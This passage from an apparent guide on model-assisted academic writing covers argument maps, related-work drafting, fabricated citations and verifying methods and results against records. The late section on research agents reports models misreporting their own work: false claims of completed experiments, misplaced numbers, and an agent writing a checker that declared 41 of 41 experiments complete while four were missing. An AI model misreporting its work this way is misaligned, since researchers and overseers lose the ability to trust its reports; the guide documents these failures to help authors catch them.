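An author who can't reduce a paragraph to one claim has usually put two in it, or none. For the discussion section of the imaginary reminder trial, the list might look like this:

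| Paragraph | Claim | Depends on | Support in the paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reminders reduced missed appointments | Attendance in both groups | Yes, in the results |
| 2 | Patients had been missing appointments because they forgot | Patients' reasons for not coming | None; nobody asked them |
| 3 | Reminders would work equally well at other clinics | Paragraph 2, and evidence that patients elsewhere also forget | None |
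| 4 | Younger patients replied to more messages | Number of replies by age | Yes, in the results |
| 5 | Clinics should introduce reminders | Paragraphs 1 and 3, and the cost of reminders | Only paragraph 1 |

The list shows that the recommendation in paragraph 5 rests partly on a guess about forgetfulness in paragraph 2. A reader who checked only the transitions would miss this, because paragraph 3 would follow smoothly from paragraph 2. Unless the author can find out why patients stayed away, paragraph 2 should present forgetfulness as a possibility, and paragraph 5 should either recommend reminders only for clinics like the one in the trial or propose a trial elsewhere. Paragraph 4 is true, but the argument doesn't depend on it, so it probably belongs in the results. No paragraph covers cost, and the sentence from the earlier example could start one.

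The list also brings together claims that are far apart in the paper, which makes contradictions easier to see. *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) describes a method for scoring essays, and its quality criteria are useful questions to ask at this stage. The quality score leaves out fluency, because including it would favour AI-generated text. Half of the score depends on whether claims, reasons and evidence contradict each other, and the other half on whether the reasons support the claims, the evidence supports the reasons, and there are leaps in the logic.

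A model can produce a list of this kind too. *EduResearchBench* (2026), a set of research-writing tasks in education, includes a prompt that asks a model to number the claims in a paper, draw arrows from each claim to the ones it supports, and mark weak or missing support. For every gap, the model must give the location, the reason and a possible fix. Since models still struggle to pick out scientific arguments, authors should make their own list first and then compare. A difference between the two lists means that the model misread the paragraph or that the paragraph doesn't make the author's reasoning clear. Asking the model to quote the exact sentence behind each arrow also helps, because a model, like a sympathetic reader, can easily fill in a plausible step that is missing from the paper.

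Some evidence suggests that an explicit map of the reasoning improves the text. *LECTOR* (2026) combines a small language model with a graph of a paper's reasoning and uses it to write introductions. Eight experts compared its introductions for 20 papers with those by o3, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025. LECTOR scored higher for logical coherence, with 4.05 out of 5, while o3 scored higher for writing quality. Their overall scores were almost equal, at 3.73 and 3.71, but the experts ranked o3's introduction first more often (49% of the time against 41%), perhaps because its prose was better. The experiment tested only a language model, so authors who map out their own reasoning may benefit more or less.

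The check doesn't test whether the paper's figures are correct, so it won't catch a number that a model has copied wrongly. Only the cited works can show whether they support the links between the figures. The check is worth repeating after any rewrite by a model. If the model has merged sentences, as Llama 3.1 did, an author can go down the "depends on" column and look for each item in the new version. If a reason has disappeared, the new version will state the claim without it, probably under a clearer heading than before.

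## Writing the introduction and citing sources

A paper's argument begins in its introduction, where most of the evidence comes from other people's work. The authors have to establish what researchers already know, what is missing, and how their paper fills the gap. For the imaginary reminder trial, they might write that text messages reduce missed appointments at large hospitals, that nobody has tested them at small clinics, and that their trial does so. If the first statement is wrong, they may have no reason to expect reminders to work at a clinic. If the second is wrong, they have repeated someone else's trial without acknowledging it.

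It can be hard to know whether a research gap exists. "Nobody has tested reminders at small clinics" is a claim about every paper in the field, so it has to be supported by a search rather than a single citation. A model that works only from a folder of papers supplied by the author can establish at most that none of those papers fills the gap. The author can more safely state how far the search went, for example that two named databases contained no trials at clinics with fewer than five doctors.

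### Connecting earlier studies

Li and Ouyang (2024), in *Related Work and Citation Text Generation*, surveyed twenty attempts to automate the related-work section. They argue that a series of generic summaries isn't enough, and that authors need a coherent story that connects each earlier work to their own. Here is a constructed paragraph for the reminder trial that fails this test:

> Study A tested text-message reminders at three hospitals. Study B interviewed patients who had missed appointments at small clinics. Study C compared telephone calls with letters.

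A second version uses the same three studies to build an argument:

> Reminders by text message (Study A) or telephone (Study C) reduce missed appointments at hospitals. Patients at small clinics often miss appointments for reasons other than forgetting, such as the cost of travel (Study B), so reminders may help less there. We tested text message reminders at one such clinic.

The second paragraph gives each study a purpose and explains why the new trial was worth doing. It also contains an error, discussed below, that the first paragraph doesn't.

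Al Sikaiti and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing*, sort the faults of introductions and related-work sections into four categories. Four annotators marked 395 faulty passages in 137 such sections from papers on language technology.

| Category | Fault | Passages | Agreement (Cohen's kappa) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported claim | A statement about earlier work has no citation | 189 | 0.40 |
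| Format | A citation breaks the conventions, for example by leaving out the year | 96 | 0.83 |
| Lacks synthesis | The authors summarise earlier work without connecting it to their own argument or contribution | 68 | 0.43 |
| Coherence | Cited works follow one another without a clear relation between them | 42 | 0.33 |

Cohen's kappa is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Agreement was high only for format, where annotators can apply a rule. The figures come from ten sections that all four annotators read. If those sections were typical, they contained only about three coherence faults.

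Some of the disagreement was about where a fault begins and ends. In one case, two annotators marked only the phrase "In contrast to most prior work", while two others marked the whole sentence. On a looser measure that gives credit for overlapping passages, coherence has the highest agreement of the four, at 0.69. So two careful readers may agree that a paragraph is incoherent but mark different sentences.

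People wrote all of these papers, so the counts show that a bare list of studies doesn't prove a model wrote the section. The counts can't show how common each fault is in ordinary papers, because Al Sikaiti and Kochmar selected papers whose reviewers seemed to have criticised the introduction or related work.

A model may not be much help in finding these faults either. The passages GPT-5 flagged overlapped poorly with those the annotators flagged, with scores ranging from 0.04 out of 1 for missing synthesis to 0.50 for longer unsupported claims. The annotators often disagreed with one another too, so it is hard to say how much of the mismatch came from GPT-5's mistakes.

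### Related work written by models

Models, like people, struggle with synthesis, and in early tests they struggled more. Li and Ouyang (2024), in *Explaining Relationships Among Research Papers*, had GPT-4 write related-work sections for existing papers, mostly in computer science. Each of 27 researchers judged eight versions for a paper of their own or one close to their work. The versions differed in the information GPT-4 received, such as summaries of the cited papers or notes on how other authors had cited them.

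An automatic tagger then separated citations that describe what a paper did from those that mention it briefly, for instance as the origin of a tool. Brief mentions made up 65% of the citations in the published sections, but between 19% and 40% in GPT-4's versions. GPT-4 spent most of its sentences summarising one paper after another, including papers that needed only a mention. One judge complained that the papers with longer descriptions were "not the most central ones", and another asked why the text focused on approaches from 20 years ago.

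The sections were mostly accurate, averaging fewer than one factual error each, and more than half of the judges wrote that the sections would make good first drafts. They were weakest at choosing what to emphasise and how to connect it. Li and Ouyang's survey includes similar evidence from another group, who found that human-written sections cited significantly more papers per sentence than purely machine-written ones.

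In Li and Ouyang's experiment, text written with a short plan of the main ideas tended to score higher. Of the 27 judges, 13 gave a higher overall score to the version written with the plan, 6 to an otherwise identical version without it, and 8 scored them equally. However, the plan was a model's summary of the published section, so it revealed part of the answer. Authors can supply an equally good plan only once they have worked out what the section should argue.

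Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) tested accuracy more strictly in *Expert Preference-based Evaluation of Automated Related Work Generation*. For each of 50 papers on language processing and computer vision, they gave models the title, abstract and introduction of every paper to be cited, then checked whether every sentence with a citation agreed with the supplied text. OpenAI's o3-mini did best of the four models in the main test, but only 20% of its first drafts passed. Llama 3.3's pass rate was 10%.

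This result is less bad than it sounds, because a single bad citation was enough to fail a draft and the papers cited 13.5 works on average. If 89% of the citations were sound and the errors were independent of one another, only about a fifth of the drafts would pass. The judge was also a language model, GPT-4o, which had been right on 82% of 50 test examples. If it wrongly rejected 5% of sound citations, it would fail about half of all perfect drafts. The true share of accurate drafts could be well above 20%, though an author would still have to check every draft.

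In the same experiment, all four models positioned the paper among earlier studies in every draft because the prompt asked for it, which complicates the common criticism that models don't do this. The check covered only whether such statements were present, not whether claims of novelty were true or interesting. Emphasis was harder to fix. Şahinuç and colleagues compared the amount of text about each cited work with the amount in the published section, and a large gap remained for every model even after several rounds of feedback.

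Feedback sometimes made the drafts worse. o3-mini's citations became less accurate over the five rounds, and models could spoil one part of a draft while correcting another. When the researchers held back a quarter of the papers until the third round, three of the four models then left out more of the works they were supposed to cite. An author using a model for this task should probably gather all the sources before asking for a draft and request changes one at a time.

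These four models are now old, and so is the one in a more recent evaluation. Chaudhry, Hao and Alwahaby (2026), in *LLMs for Academic Workflows*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 20 literature reviews on AI in education. It wrote two for each of ten questions, one from a single long input and one built up from shorter inputs. Two specialists marked ten reviews each on 15 criteria. Scores ranged from 52 to 61 out of 75, which placed 18 reviews in "good" and two in "excellent".

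The written comments were less favourable. Many reviews summarised studies without evaluating or connecting them. Reviews generated from long inputs repeated themselves more often but tended to cite more relevant work. A review on ethics and algorithmic bias left out two of the field's most cited researchers but included a paper on training AI to play the video game StarCraft. The missing researchers' work may not have been in the two open databases that supplied the sources.

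The marking scheme helps explain why descriptive reviews scored so well. Only two of the 15 criteria covered synthesis and critical analysis, while others covered spelling, grammar and the variety of conjunctions. A review with the lowest mark on both synthesis and analysis and full marks elsewhere would score 67, well within the "excellent" range. The specialists had no human-written reviews for comparison, and Chaudhry has a stake in the result as a member of ResearchPal, which makes AI research tools. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can write an acceptable literature review, and the comments are more useful.

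No test described here used one of today's leading models, which can read dozens of full papers at once and may well connect them better. But no model can identify which earlier study led an author to start the project unless the author mentions it. Li and Ouyang also warn against treating the section as a chore to automate, because writing it makes researchers think about where their contribution fits. A reasonable compromise is for the author to group the papers, write one sentence on what each group shows, and mark the few that need a full description, then have the model draft from those notes.

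### References to works that do not exist

A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that doesn't exist, or one with made-up details. Language models are prone to this error because references have a very regular format and largely arbitrary content. For example, the text around a journal's name doesn't determine the page numbers.

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 fabricated references in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, found them by scanning 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and having its staff check the references that the software couldn't find. The fabrications were in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned, and three to five reviewers had read each paper.

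Ansari counted 66 of the references as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Four had a working identifier that led to a different paper. Two contained unfilled placeholders, including one that gave the author as "Firstname Lastname". The last one had a plausible title and an author who may be a real researcher in the field. Ansari did the sorting alone, and the boundaries between the categories are fairly loose.

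Of the 53 affected papers, 49 had only one or two fabricated references, while one had 13. Ansari takes the low numbers as a sign that the authors used AI lightly, perhaps to fill gaps. That doesn't follow, since an author could let a model write the entire paper and then catch most of the bad references.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched a larger set of papers, all 17,842 from three major conferences on language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Their software extracted more than 740,000 references. For references that seemed to come from the field's main archive or the preprint server arXiv, it searched several databases for matching titles and flagged a reference if no title was at least 90% similar. The researchers then checked the flagged references by hand, stopping at the first fabrication in each paper.

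| Conferences | Papers examined | With a fabricated reference | Share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2024 | 7,236 | 20 | 0.3% | Sakai and colleagues |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2025 | 10,606 | 275 | 2.6% | Sakai and colleagues |
| EMNLP 2025 alone | 4,167 | 154 | 3.7% | Sakai and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 4,841 | 53 | 1.1% | Ansari |

The share rose about ninefold in a year. The figures for the language conferences are minimums because the search covered only some of the references. The difference between EMNLP and NeurIPS is less informative because the two groups used different software and definitions, and Sakai and colleagues included workshop papers.

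A later count found the same trend on a smaller scale in computing education research. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) identified 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, all of them recent. In the proceedings of the field's SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

A fabricated reference shows that the citing author can't have read the work, but it doesn't prove that they used a language model. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper supposedly presented at ACL 2024, and more than one published paper cites it. An author could have copied the entry in good faith. Ansari traced another fabrication to an early version of someone else's preprint and suspects that a model learned it from there, though a person could have copied it just as easily.

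For this reason, Sakai and colleagues argue against immediate penalties and would rather give authors tools to check references before submission. Conferences and archives seem to be stricter. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) lists a statement from ACL 2026 on rejecting such papers without review and a *Nature* news article on researchers facing an arXiv ban for using fabricated references.

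Penalties make false alarms more serious. Sakai and colleagues' software flagged 2,950 papers, but only 295 had a fabricated reference. In many of the others, the software had misread a reference, or the cited title differed slightly from the one in the database. About 5% of papers with one flagged reference contained a fabrication, compared with 77% of those with four or more. A single warning from a tool like this is a reason to check the reference, but it is very weak evidence against the author.

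### Real works with wrong details

Authors misspelled names and copied wrong page numbers long before language models existed. These errors do less harm than an invented reference because readers can usually still find the work. Sakai and colleagues therefore counted a reference that resembled a real paper as fabricated only if at least two important details, such as the title and authors, matched no reliable source.

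A language model can get several details of a reference wrong at once. One of the NeurIPS references was to a real paper on a reasoning test called MuSR, but it left out two authors, added one who had nothing to do with the paper, and gave the wrong conference and year. A reviewer who knew the paper might recognise the title and not check the rest. Reference managers can also import errors from databases. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar both list a 2019 OpenAI report without its first author, Alex Ray.

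A working link to the wrong paper is particularly hard to notice, because many people stop checking once a link opens. Ansari recorded such links as the main or secondary fault in 33 of the 100 fabricated references.

### Real works that do not support the sentence

The counts above leave out references to real works that don't support the claims they're cited for. Sakai and colleagues didn't look for them, and Ansari points out that GPTZero's software wouldn't have detected them. Al Sikaiti and Kochmar's categories also miss them, because the annotators looked for missing citations and didn't open the cited papers. Such references could be much more common than invented ones, but these studies don't show whether they are.

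For example, the improved paragraph about reminders cites Study C for the statement that telephone reminders reduce missed appointments. Study C compared telephone calls with letters, so it could show that calls work better than letters, but not that they work better than no reminder. The original list of summaries described Study C correctly, and the error entered when the rewriting put it in the same sentence as Study A. Better synthesis creates more opportunities for this kind of error because the author is making claims about what several studies show together.

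This can also happen when a model drops a hedge or extends a finding from one group of patients to all patients. The cited paper may also mention the finding only in its introduction and credit an earlier study. The author should then read and cite the earlier study, which may report something different.

Models often have too little text. According to Li and Ouyang's survey, most automated systems represented a cited paper by its title and abstract, partly because the full text was too long or behind a paywall. Length is much less of a problem for current models, but paywalls remain. More text doesn't guarantee accuracy. When Li and Ouyang gave GPT-4 the most relevant sentences from each cited paper and had it rewrite the section, 44% of the judges thought the writing had improved, but 30% thought the result was less accurate.

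### Checking whether a reference exists

This check is mostly mechanical, and software can do much of it. For each reference:

1. Find the work on the publisher's site, in the conference proceedings or on the preprint server. A Google Scholar entry isn't enough.
2. Compare the authors, title, venue and year with the reference. They must all match the same work.
3. Follow the identifier, such as a DOI (the permanent code that most journals give an article), and make sure it leads to that work.
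4. Replace the reference with the one the publisher provides, so that no details typed by a model remain.

Ansari recommends the comparison in steps 2 and 3 because checking a single detail misses many fabrications. A fabricated reference may have a real author, a plausible title and a working link, but only a real reference has all three for the same paper. The check is also worth repeating after a model has edited the manuscript, because the model may change a reference even when asked only to improve the wording.

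### Checking whether a reference supports the sentence

For this, someone has to open the cited work, find the passage that is supposed to support the sentence and compare the two. Suppose an author has written "Text-message reminders reduce missed appointments by a third", and the source is a trial at one hospital. The comparison might look like this:

| | The sentence | The cited trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
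| Patients | All | Adults at one eye department |
| Compared with | No reminder, by implication | A letter |
| Result | A third fewer missed appointments | 10% missed, against 15% |
| Certainty | "Reduce" | The interval runs from 11 points lower to 1 point higher |

The figure is correct, since 10% is a third less than 15%. Someone checking quickly would find both percentages in the abstract and stop there. But the trial doesn't support a general statement about reminders, and text messages may have been no better than letters. The author could write that one trial found fewer missed appointments with text messages than with letters, though the difference could have been due to chance.

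Language models can help an author compare citation sentences with the cited papers, but their verdicts aren't reliable enough to replace the author's own check. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) tested how well models judge related-work sections on three questions, including whether the citation sentences agree with the cited papers. GPT-5.2 was right 83% of the time overall, and the citation question was one of the harder ones. At that accuracy, a model would misjudge six or seven of the 39 references in the median paper in Sakai and colleagues' collection, and the author wouldn't know which. Newer models may well do better.

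Even with a much better model, deciding whether a source supports a claim would be partly a matter of judgment. Whether a hospital trial supports a sentence about clinics depends on how similar the two settings are, and perhaps neither paper discusses that. Someone who knows the clinics can decide, or can narrow the sentence so that it no longer depends on the similarity.

A model is more useful for finding the passage that supports a claim. The author can ask it to quote the exact words, then search for them in the source. If the words aren't there, the model made them up, and the author still has no evidence for the claim. If they are there, the author should also read the surrounding paragraph, since a limit on the finding may come a sentence or two later.

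Checking 39 references at ten minutes each would take six and a half hours, though much less if the author made notes while reading. An author short of time should start with the few works that establish what is known and what is missing, because the case for the paper depends on them. A citation that just credits the makers of a standard statistics package can wait, and may need only a check that the work exists.

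## Describing methods and results

An author can check a reference against a published paper, but nearly every sentence in a methods or results section depends on a fact that may exist only in a spreadsheet, a folder of code or a researcher's memory. In the imaginary reminder trial, a language model could write "Patients received a reminder 24 hours before each appointment" without knowing how the researchers set up the messaging software. Since a day ahead is a natural time for a reminder, a co-author would probably not notice if the time were wrong.

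This makes methods and results the riskiest parts of a paper to delegate to a language model. Holzwarth and colleagues found far fewer signs of language model use in methods sections than in discussions. Authors may already sense the risk, or they may need less help because they reuse methods text from their earlier papers.

### Rewriting published papers from short summaries

Counting the errors in a machine-written methods section requires knowing what the researchers did, so *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2026) starts from finished papers. Its dataset, PaperWrite-Bench, contains 51 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and 2026. The evaluation procedure, PaperRecon, reduces each paper to a summary, has a writing agent rebuild the paper from that summary, and compares the result with the original.

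GPT-5 wrote the summaries, which averaged 463 words, and the researchers checked that each contained enough to rebuild the paper. The agent also received the paper's figures, tables, section headings, reference list with abstracts and, where available, code. The agents ran in Claude Code and Codex, programs from Anthropic and OpenAI that let a model work with files.

To measure coverage, the researchers listed the points each section should contain, usually ten to fifteen, and GPT-5.4 scored each point from 1 (absent) to 5 (complete and accurate). To find errors, GPT-5.4 picked out every checkable claim in the new paper and labeled it as supported by the original, contradicting it, or neutral (not mentioned in the original). A contradiction counted as major if it would mislead a reader, for example by giving a wrong number or misdescribing the method. A second agent then checked the flagged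 claims against the original's source files and removed false alarms.

| Model and program | Coverage, out of 5 | Major contradictions per paper | In the method section | In the experiments section |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Code | 3.49 | 12.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 3.86 | 10.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5, Codex | 3.26 | 10.2 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 3.59 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

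Sonnet 4.6 covered the most but made about ten major errors per paper, while GPT-5.4 covered less and made three. Miyai and colleagues call this a trade-off, but a model can improve on both measures, as GPT-5.4 did over GPT-5 in coverage and accuracy. For a methods section, the GPT-5.4 result seems clearly preferable, because a co-author who knows the study can notice a missing detail and add it but may overlook a wrong one that looks like the rest.

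About 80% of Sonnet 4.6's major errors were in the method and experiments sections, while the abstract and introduction together had one per paper. GPT-5.4's errors followed the same pattern. These counts are not adjusted for length, and the method and experiments sections are usually longer, so part of the difference is that they contain more claims.

The researchers checked 97 of the flagged contradictions by hand and confirmed 96% of them, so the counts contain few false alarms. The check didn't measure how many errors GPT-5.4 missed, so the true totals could be higher. GPT-5.4 also judged papers it had written itself, and it may be worse at noticing its own kind of mistake. The second agent couldn't make up for that, because it looked only at claims GPT-5.4 had already flagged. But GPT-5.4 found ten errors per paper in GPT-5's work, and the two models are closely related, so this bias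 probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

### Thirteen errors in one paper

Miyai and colleagues reprint a paper rewritten by Sonnet 4.6, with the errors marked. The original paper introduced PINO, a method for animating groups of people who interact. The rewrite had 13 major contradictions, of which three concerned earlier studies, eight the method and two the experiments.

Some errors in the description of the method are wrong settings. PINO's developers ran 100 optimisation steps with a learning rate (which controls how far each step moves) of 0.003. Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the learning rate was 0.01 and that there were at most 50 steps. It isn't clear where these values came from, but both are common choices, so someone trying to repeat the experiment would have no reason to doubt them.

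None of the 13 flags concerns a score miscopied from the results tables, which the agent was given. However, the agent misread one of the tables. It wrote that each of PINO's penalties (terms that push the animation towards some goal, such as keeping people in a given area) improved its own measure without significantly harming the others. In the table, adding the penalty on people's positions raised the share of animations in which someone left the area from 0.500 to 0.917. Giving the agent the tables seems to have helped it copy scores correctly but did not stop it from misdescribing them.

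The version by Sonnet 4.6 also gives a running time of about 90 seconds for a two-person animation on a particular graphics processor. Nobody marked this as an error. If the original gives no running times, the scoring rules class the figure as neutral, even if the agent made it up. An author would count an invented measurement as a serious error, which is another reason to think the error totals are too low.

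### The effect of detailed notes

The most useful result for authors comes from a smaller test with 12 of the papers, in which Miyai and colleagues replaced the short overviews with longer ones averaging 1,492 words. Major contradictions in Sonnet 4.6's papers fell from 9.8 to 2.3, and coverage rose from 3.83 to 4.17. For the older Sonnet 4, contradictions fell from 8.8 to 5.8 and coverage rose from 3.49 to 3.64.

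The short and long overviews of EgoLife, a project on AI assistants built into smart glasses, suggest why this helped. EgoLife's system answers questions about a week of video by first retrieving relevant clips. The short overview says that it retrieves the "top-k" evidence, without saying how many clips that is. The long one specifies three 30-second clips, chosen by comparing text only. The short overview also lists only the kinds of question on which retrieval raised accuracy, while the long one adds that accuracy fell slightly, from 28.2% to 27.2%, on questions about the last two hours. A writer with only the short version has to guess the settings and could easily conclude that retrieval always helps.

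Giving Sonnet 4.6 about a thousand extra words of notes removed three-quarters of the major errors. That improvement was bigger than the one from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6 when both worked from short notes. The result fits Song and colleagues' finding that model judges preferred papers written from fuller summaries.

Notes of 1,500 words are longer than the median methods section in biomedicine, which is 1,270 words. An author who writes notes that complete has already done much of the work, so a language model saves less time than it first seems to. The notes can still be rough and written in any language.

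The test has several other limits:

- GPT-5 wrote the overviews from finished papers, whose authors had already decided which details mattered. Notes made during a study may leave out a step because everyone in the laboratory takes it for granted.
- The comparison of short and long notes covered 12 papers and two models from one company. GPT-5.4 made few errors even from short notes, so it may have less to gain.
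- All the papers were about AI. None described patients, animals or laboratory equipment.
- The original paper served as the truth. If its own authors had misreported a setting, an agent that repeated the mistake would have scored well.
- No author read and corrected the drafts, as most authors presumably would.

### When the system also ran the experiments

A system that runs the experiments has the code and the logs, so it shouldn't need to guess. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested whether having them solves the problem. They audited 75 papers by five research systems, including their own, also called ScientistOne. Each system, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted five computer engineering problems three times.

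The auditors reran each system's code and compared its score with the one in the paper. They left out one of the five problems because its scores depend on the hardware. Language models also compared each method section with the code and voted on whether the two described the same procedure.

| System | Reported score matched the rerun | Method section matched the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
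| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |

Many of the errors came from how the systems passed information to the model that wrote the paper. AI Scientist-v2 gave it summaries from four stages of the research, and one paper reported a score of 25.39 from an experiment with one component deliberately removed, although the final code scored 22.79. AutoResearchClaw's writing stage had no access to the code's logic, so it invented names for algorithms and described procedures that the code didn't follow. DeepScientist once treated a cost as a score to maximise, so the highest-cost result looked best.

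The table probably exaggerates the difference between ScientistOne and the others. Meng and colleagues designed both the audit and the system that did best on it. They also had to adapt the other systems to these problems, and they warn that this partly explains AI Scientist-v2's low figure for matching code. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs couldn't run on their own because files were missing, which is a fault but not a misreported result. However, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), who developed The AI Scientist, list incorrect implementations of the main idea among its common failures in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, even though one of its manuscripts scored above a workshop's threshold for acceptance.

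### Tying claims to records before writing

ScientistOne's approach is a useful example for authors because it establishes the facts before writing the prose. Meng and colleagues require every claim to have a recorded source. A number must trace back to an output such as a log, and a description of the method must trace back to the code that implements it. A conclusion must follow from numbers and methods that have sources of their own.

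The system first writes a plain outline that tags each factual claim with its source, such as a line in the experiment log. Software checks that every source exists and that the main score matches the recorded one. A model then looks for contradictions, exaggerations and unfair comparisons, and the system revises the outline until these checks no longer improve it. It then writes the paper one section at a time. Because rewording can change a claim, the system compares the finished sentences with their sources and corrects or deletes any that don't match.

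In 15 papers, the software found 639 numerical claims, and 627 matched the log line in their tag. Most of the other 12 were false alarms, such as the memory size of a graphics processor, and Meng and colleagues estimate that two to four were real errors. This is a very good result, but the software counted a number as matching if it was within 5% of the logged value, so a reported 12.0 would pass against a logged 12.5. The check may also fail to flag a correct number that appears in a sentence about something else.

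Even with this method, someone who knows the code still has to read the paper. The one ScientistOne paper that failed the comparison with its code described an evolutionary search guided by a language model, but the program was a fixed set of routing rules that never called one.

### Tests of models from late 2026

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested newer models on harder work. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, and nine agents each carried out the computations and wrote a paper for every proposal. GPT-6 Astra judged all 135 papers against detailed criteria for integrity, and 114 failed. The text and code didn't match in 90 papers, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and 68 contained false claims of completed work.

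A single unmet criterion was enough to fail a paper, so these figures make most of the papers look worse than they were. The newest models did much better than the rest. GPT-6 Astra failed on four of the 15 papers and met 98% of the criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 failed on 11 but met 90% of the criteria, while six other agents failed on all 15. Some faults were small, such as claiming 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, or ten repeated runs when the agent had done nine.

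GPT-6 Astra judged its own work, as GPT-5.4 had in PaperRecon. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) also had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers. It passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Both judges rated the papers by OpenAI's models as the cleanest, so the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the number of failures.

To find out what the wrong numbers were, Alfaqeeh and colleagues also searched the agents' files for the source of 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. Of these, 211 were reported results, and most of the rest were settings. The files supported 158 of the results. Another 47 were in the files but belonged to something else, and six had no source. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers found that about four in five unsupported numbers were real values in the wrong place.

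In some cases, an agent reported a standard deviation as an average, or the older method's result as the new method's. In others, it reported the result of one run as the average of three. One number came from a log line that recorded how long a step had taken.

An author who searches the results files for each number will therefore miss most of these errors. A program that ran this search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. One reported result, 0.1000, matched 24 entries in the agent's files, and the closest match was a configuration setting. Claude Opus 5.5 was shown the sentence containing each number and the most likely matching entries. It did better than the program but still accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced numbers.

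A stricter program by Alfaqeeh and colleagues compares the words around a number with the labels in the results file. It approved 85 numbers, 78 of them correctly. But it approved only about a third of the correct numbers, so a lack of approval is weak evidence that a number is wrong.

### Checking each sentence against the records

An author can do what that program does and, unlike the program, knows what the labels mean. The main rule is to look up what the sentence is about before comparing the value.

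1. Gather the study plan, the final analysis output, the software settings and any notes on changes made along the way.
2. Split each sentence of the draft into separate facts. "We randomly assigned 588 patients to reminders or usual care" contains the method of assignment, the number of patients and what the control group received.
3. For each result, write a description such as "share of appointments missed, reminder group, whole trial". Find that entry in the output and compare the numbers.
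4. For each comparison, confirm that both figures cover the same patients, period and measure, and calculate the difference again.
5. Go through the study plan and mark anything that the researchers planned but the draft leaves out.

Here is how this might look for part of a draft about the reminder trial:

| Sentence in the draft | What the records show | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We randomly assigned 640 patients to reminders or usual care. | The researchers invited 640 patients and assigned 588 | A real number from the wrong stage |
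| Reminders went out 24 hours before each appointment. | The software sent them 48 hours before | A usual setting in place of the actual one |
| Two researchers independently checked attendance. | One researcher did | A step that never happened |
| Patients who received reminders missed 12% of their appointments, compared with 19% for other patients. | 12% and 19%, whole trial | None |
| Reminders reduced missed appointments by 7%. | The gap is 7 percentage points, a reduction of 37% | Wrong unit |
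| Among patients under 40 who received reminders, the figure was 9%. | 9% at the first appointment, 11% over the whole trial | A real number for the wrong period |

A search for 640 and 9 would find both numbers in the files. The sentence about two researchers spells out its number, so it has no digits to search for, and a model might add such a detail because careful studies often include it.

The last step in the list requires the original plan, because you can't see from a draft alone what has been left out. Lee and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to confirm that all its experiments were complete. The program checked only the experiments in the schedule, which was already missing four of the planned ones, so it reported that 41 out of 41 were complete.

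Checking a method section against code requires reading the code as well as rerunning it. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, note that a program can reproduce the reported numbers while using a different method from the one in the paper. For example, it may define a component but never use it, or use only a small part of the dataset. Models are weak at finding such mismatches, or were recently. Woo, Lee and Huang (2026), in *YouRA*, cite a benchmark on which even top models found fewer than half of the real mismatches between papers and their code. In their own study, human evaluators confirmed 90% of the automatic warnings about invented methods and 75% of those about faked results, so a warning is worth following up but may be wrong.

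A statement isn't necessarily false because the author can't find a record for it. Some of the six numbers without a source in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' sample came from earlier publications, and others seem to have come from calculations that were done during writing and never saved. The author can redo the calculation and save it, or ask the person who did the work. If neither is possible, the author should remove the statement.

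Authors can automate some of this. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), a paper on code generation that Claude drafted in English, is to be accompanied by a public audit that compares every figure with the experiment logs and that anyone can rerun. Claude also carried out the audit, so it may have missed errors it made in the draft, but outsiders will be able to inspect the audit. A simpler measure is to have the analysis code insert its results into the manuscript, so that nobody has to copy them by hand. The author still has to check that each sentence describes its numbers correctly.

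## Matching claims to the evidence

Even when every number in a results section matches the recorded data, the author still has to decide how much to conclude from the numbers. An author can report the correct figures for missed appointments and then claim too much ("reminders solve the problem") or too little ("these figures do not show that reminders had any effect"). Language models make both mistakes, and which one they make depends largely on the model and the wording of the request.

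### One result and three claims

James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, define overstatement as wording that makes a claim stronger than the paper's evidence supports. Overstated claims are rarely false outright, so finding them requires comparing their wording with a particular result. Suppose the imaginary reminder trial took place at one clinic, where patients missed 12% of appointments with reminders and 19% without them, and the 95% interval for the difference was 2 to 12 percentage points.

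| Strength | Claim | Compared with the result |
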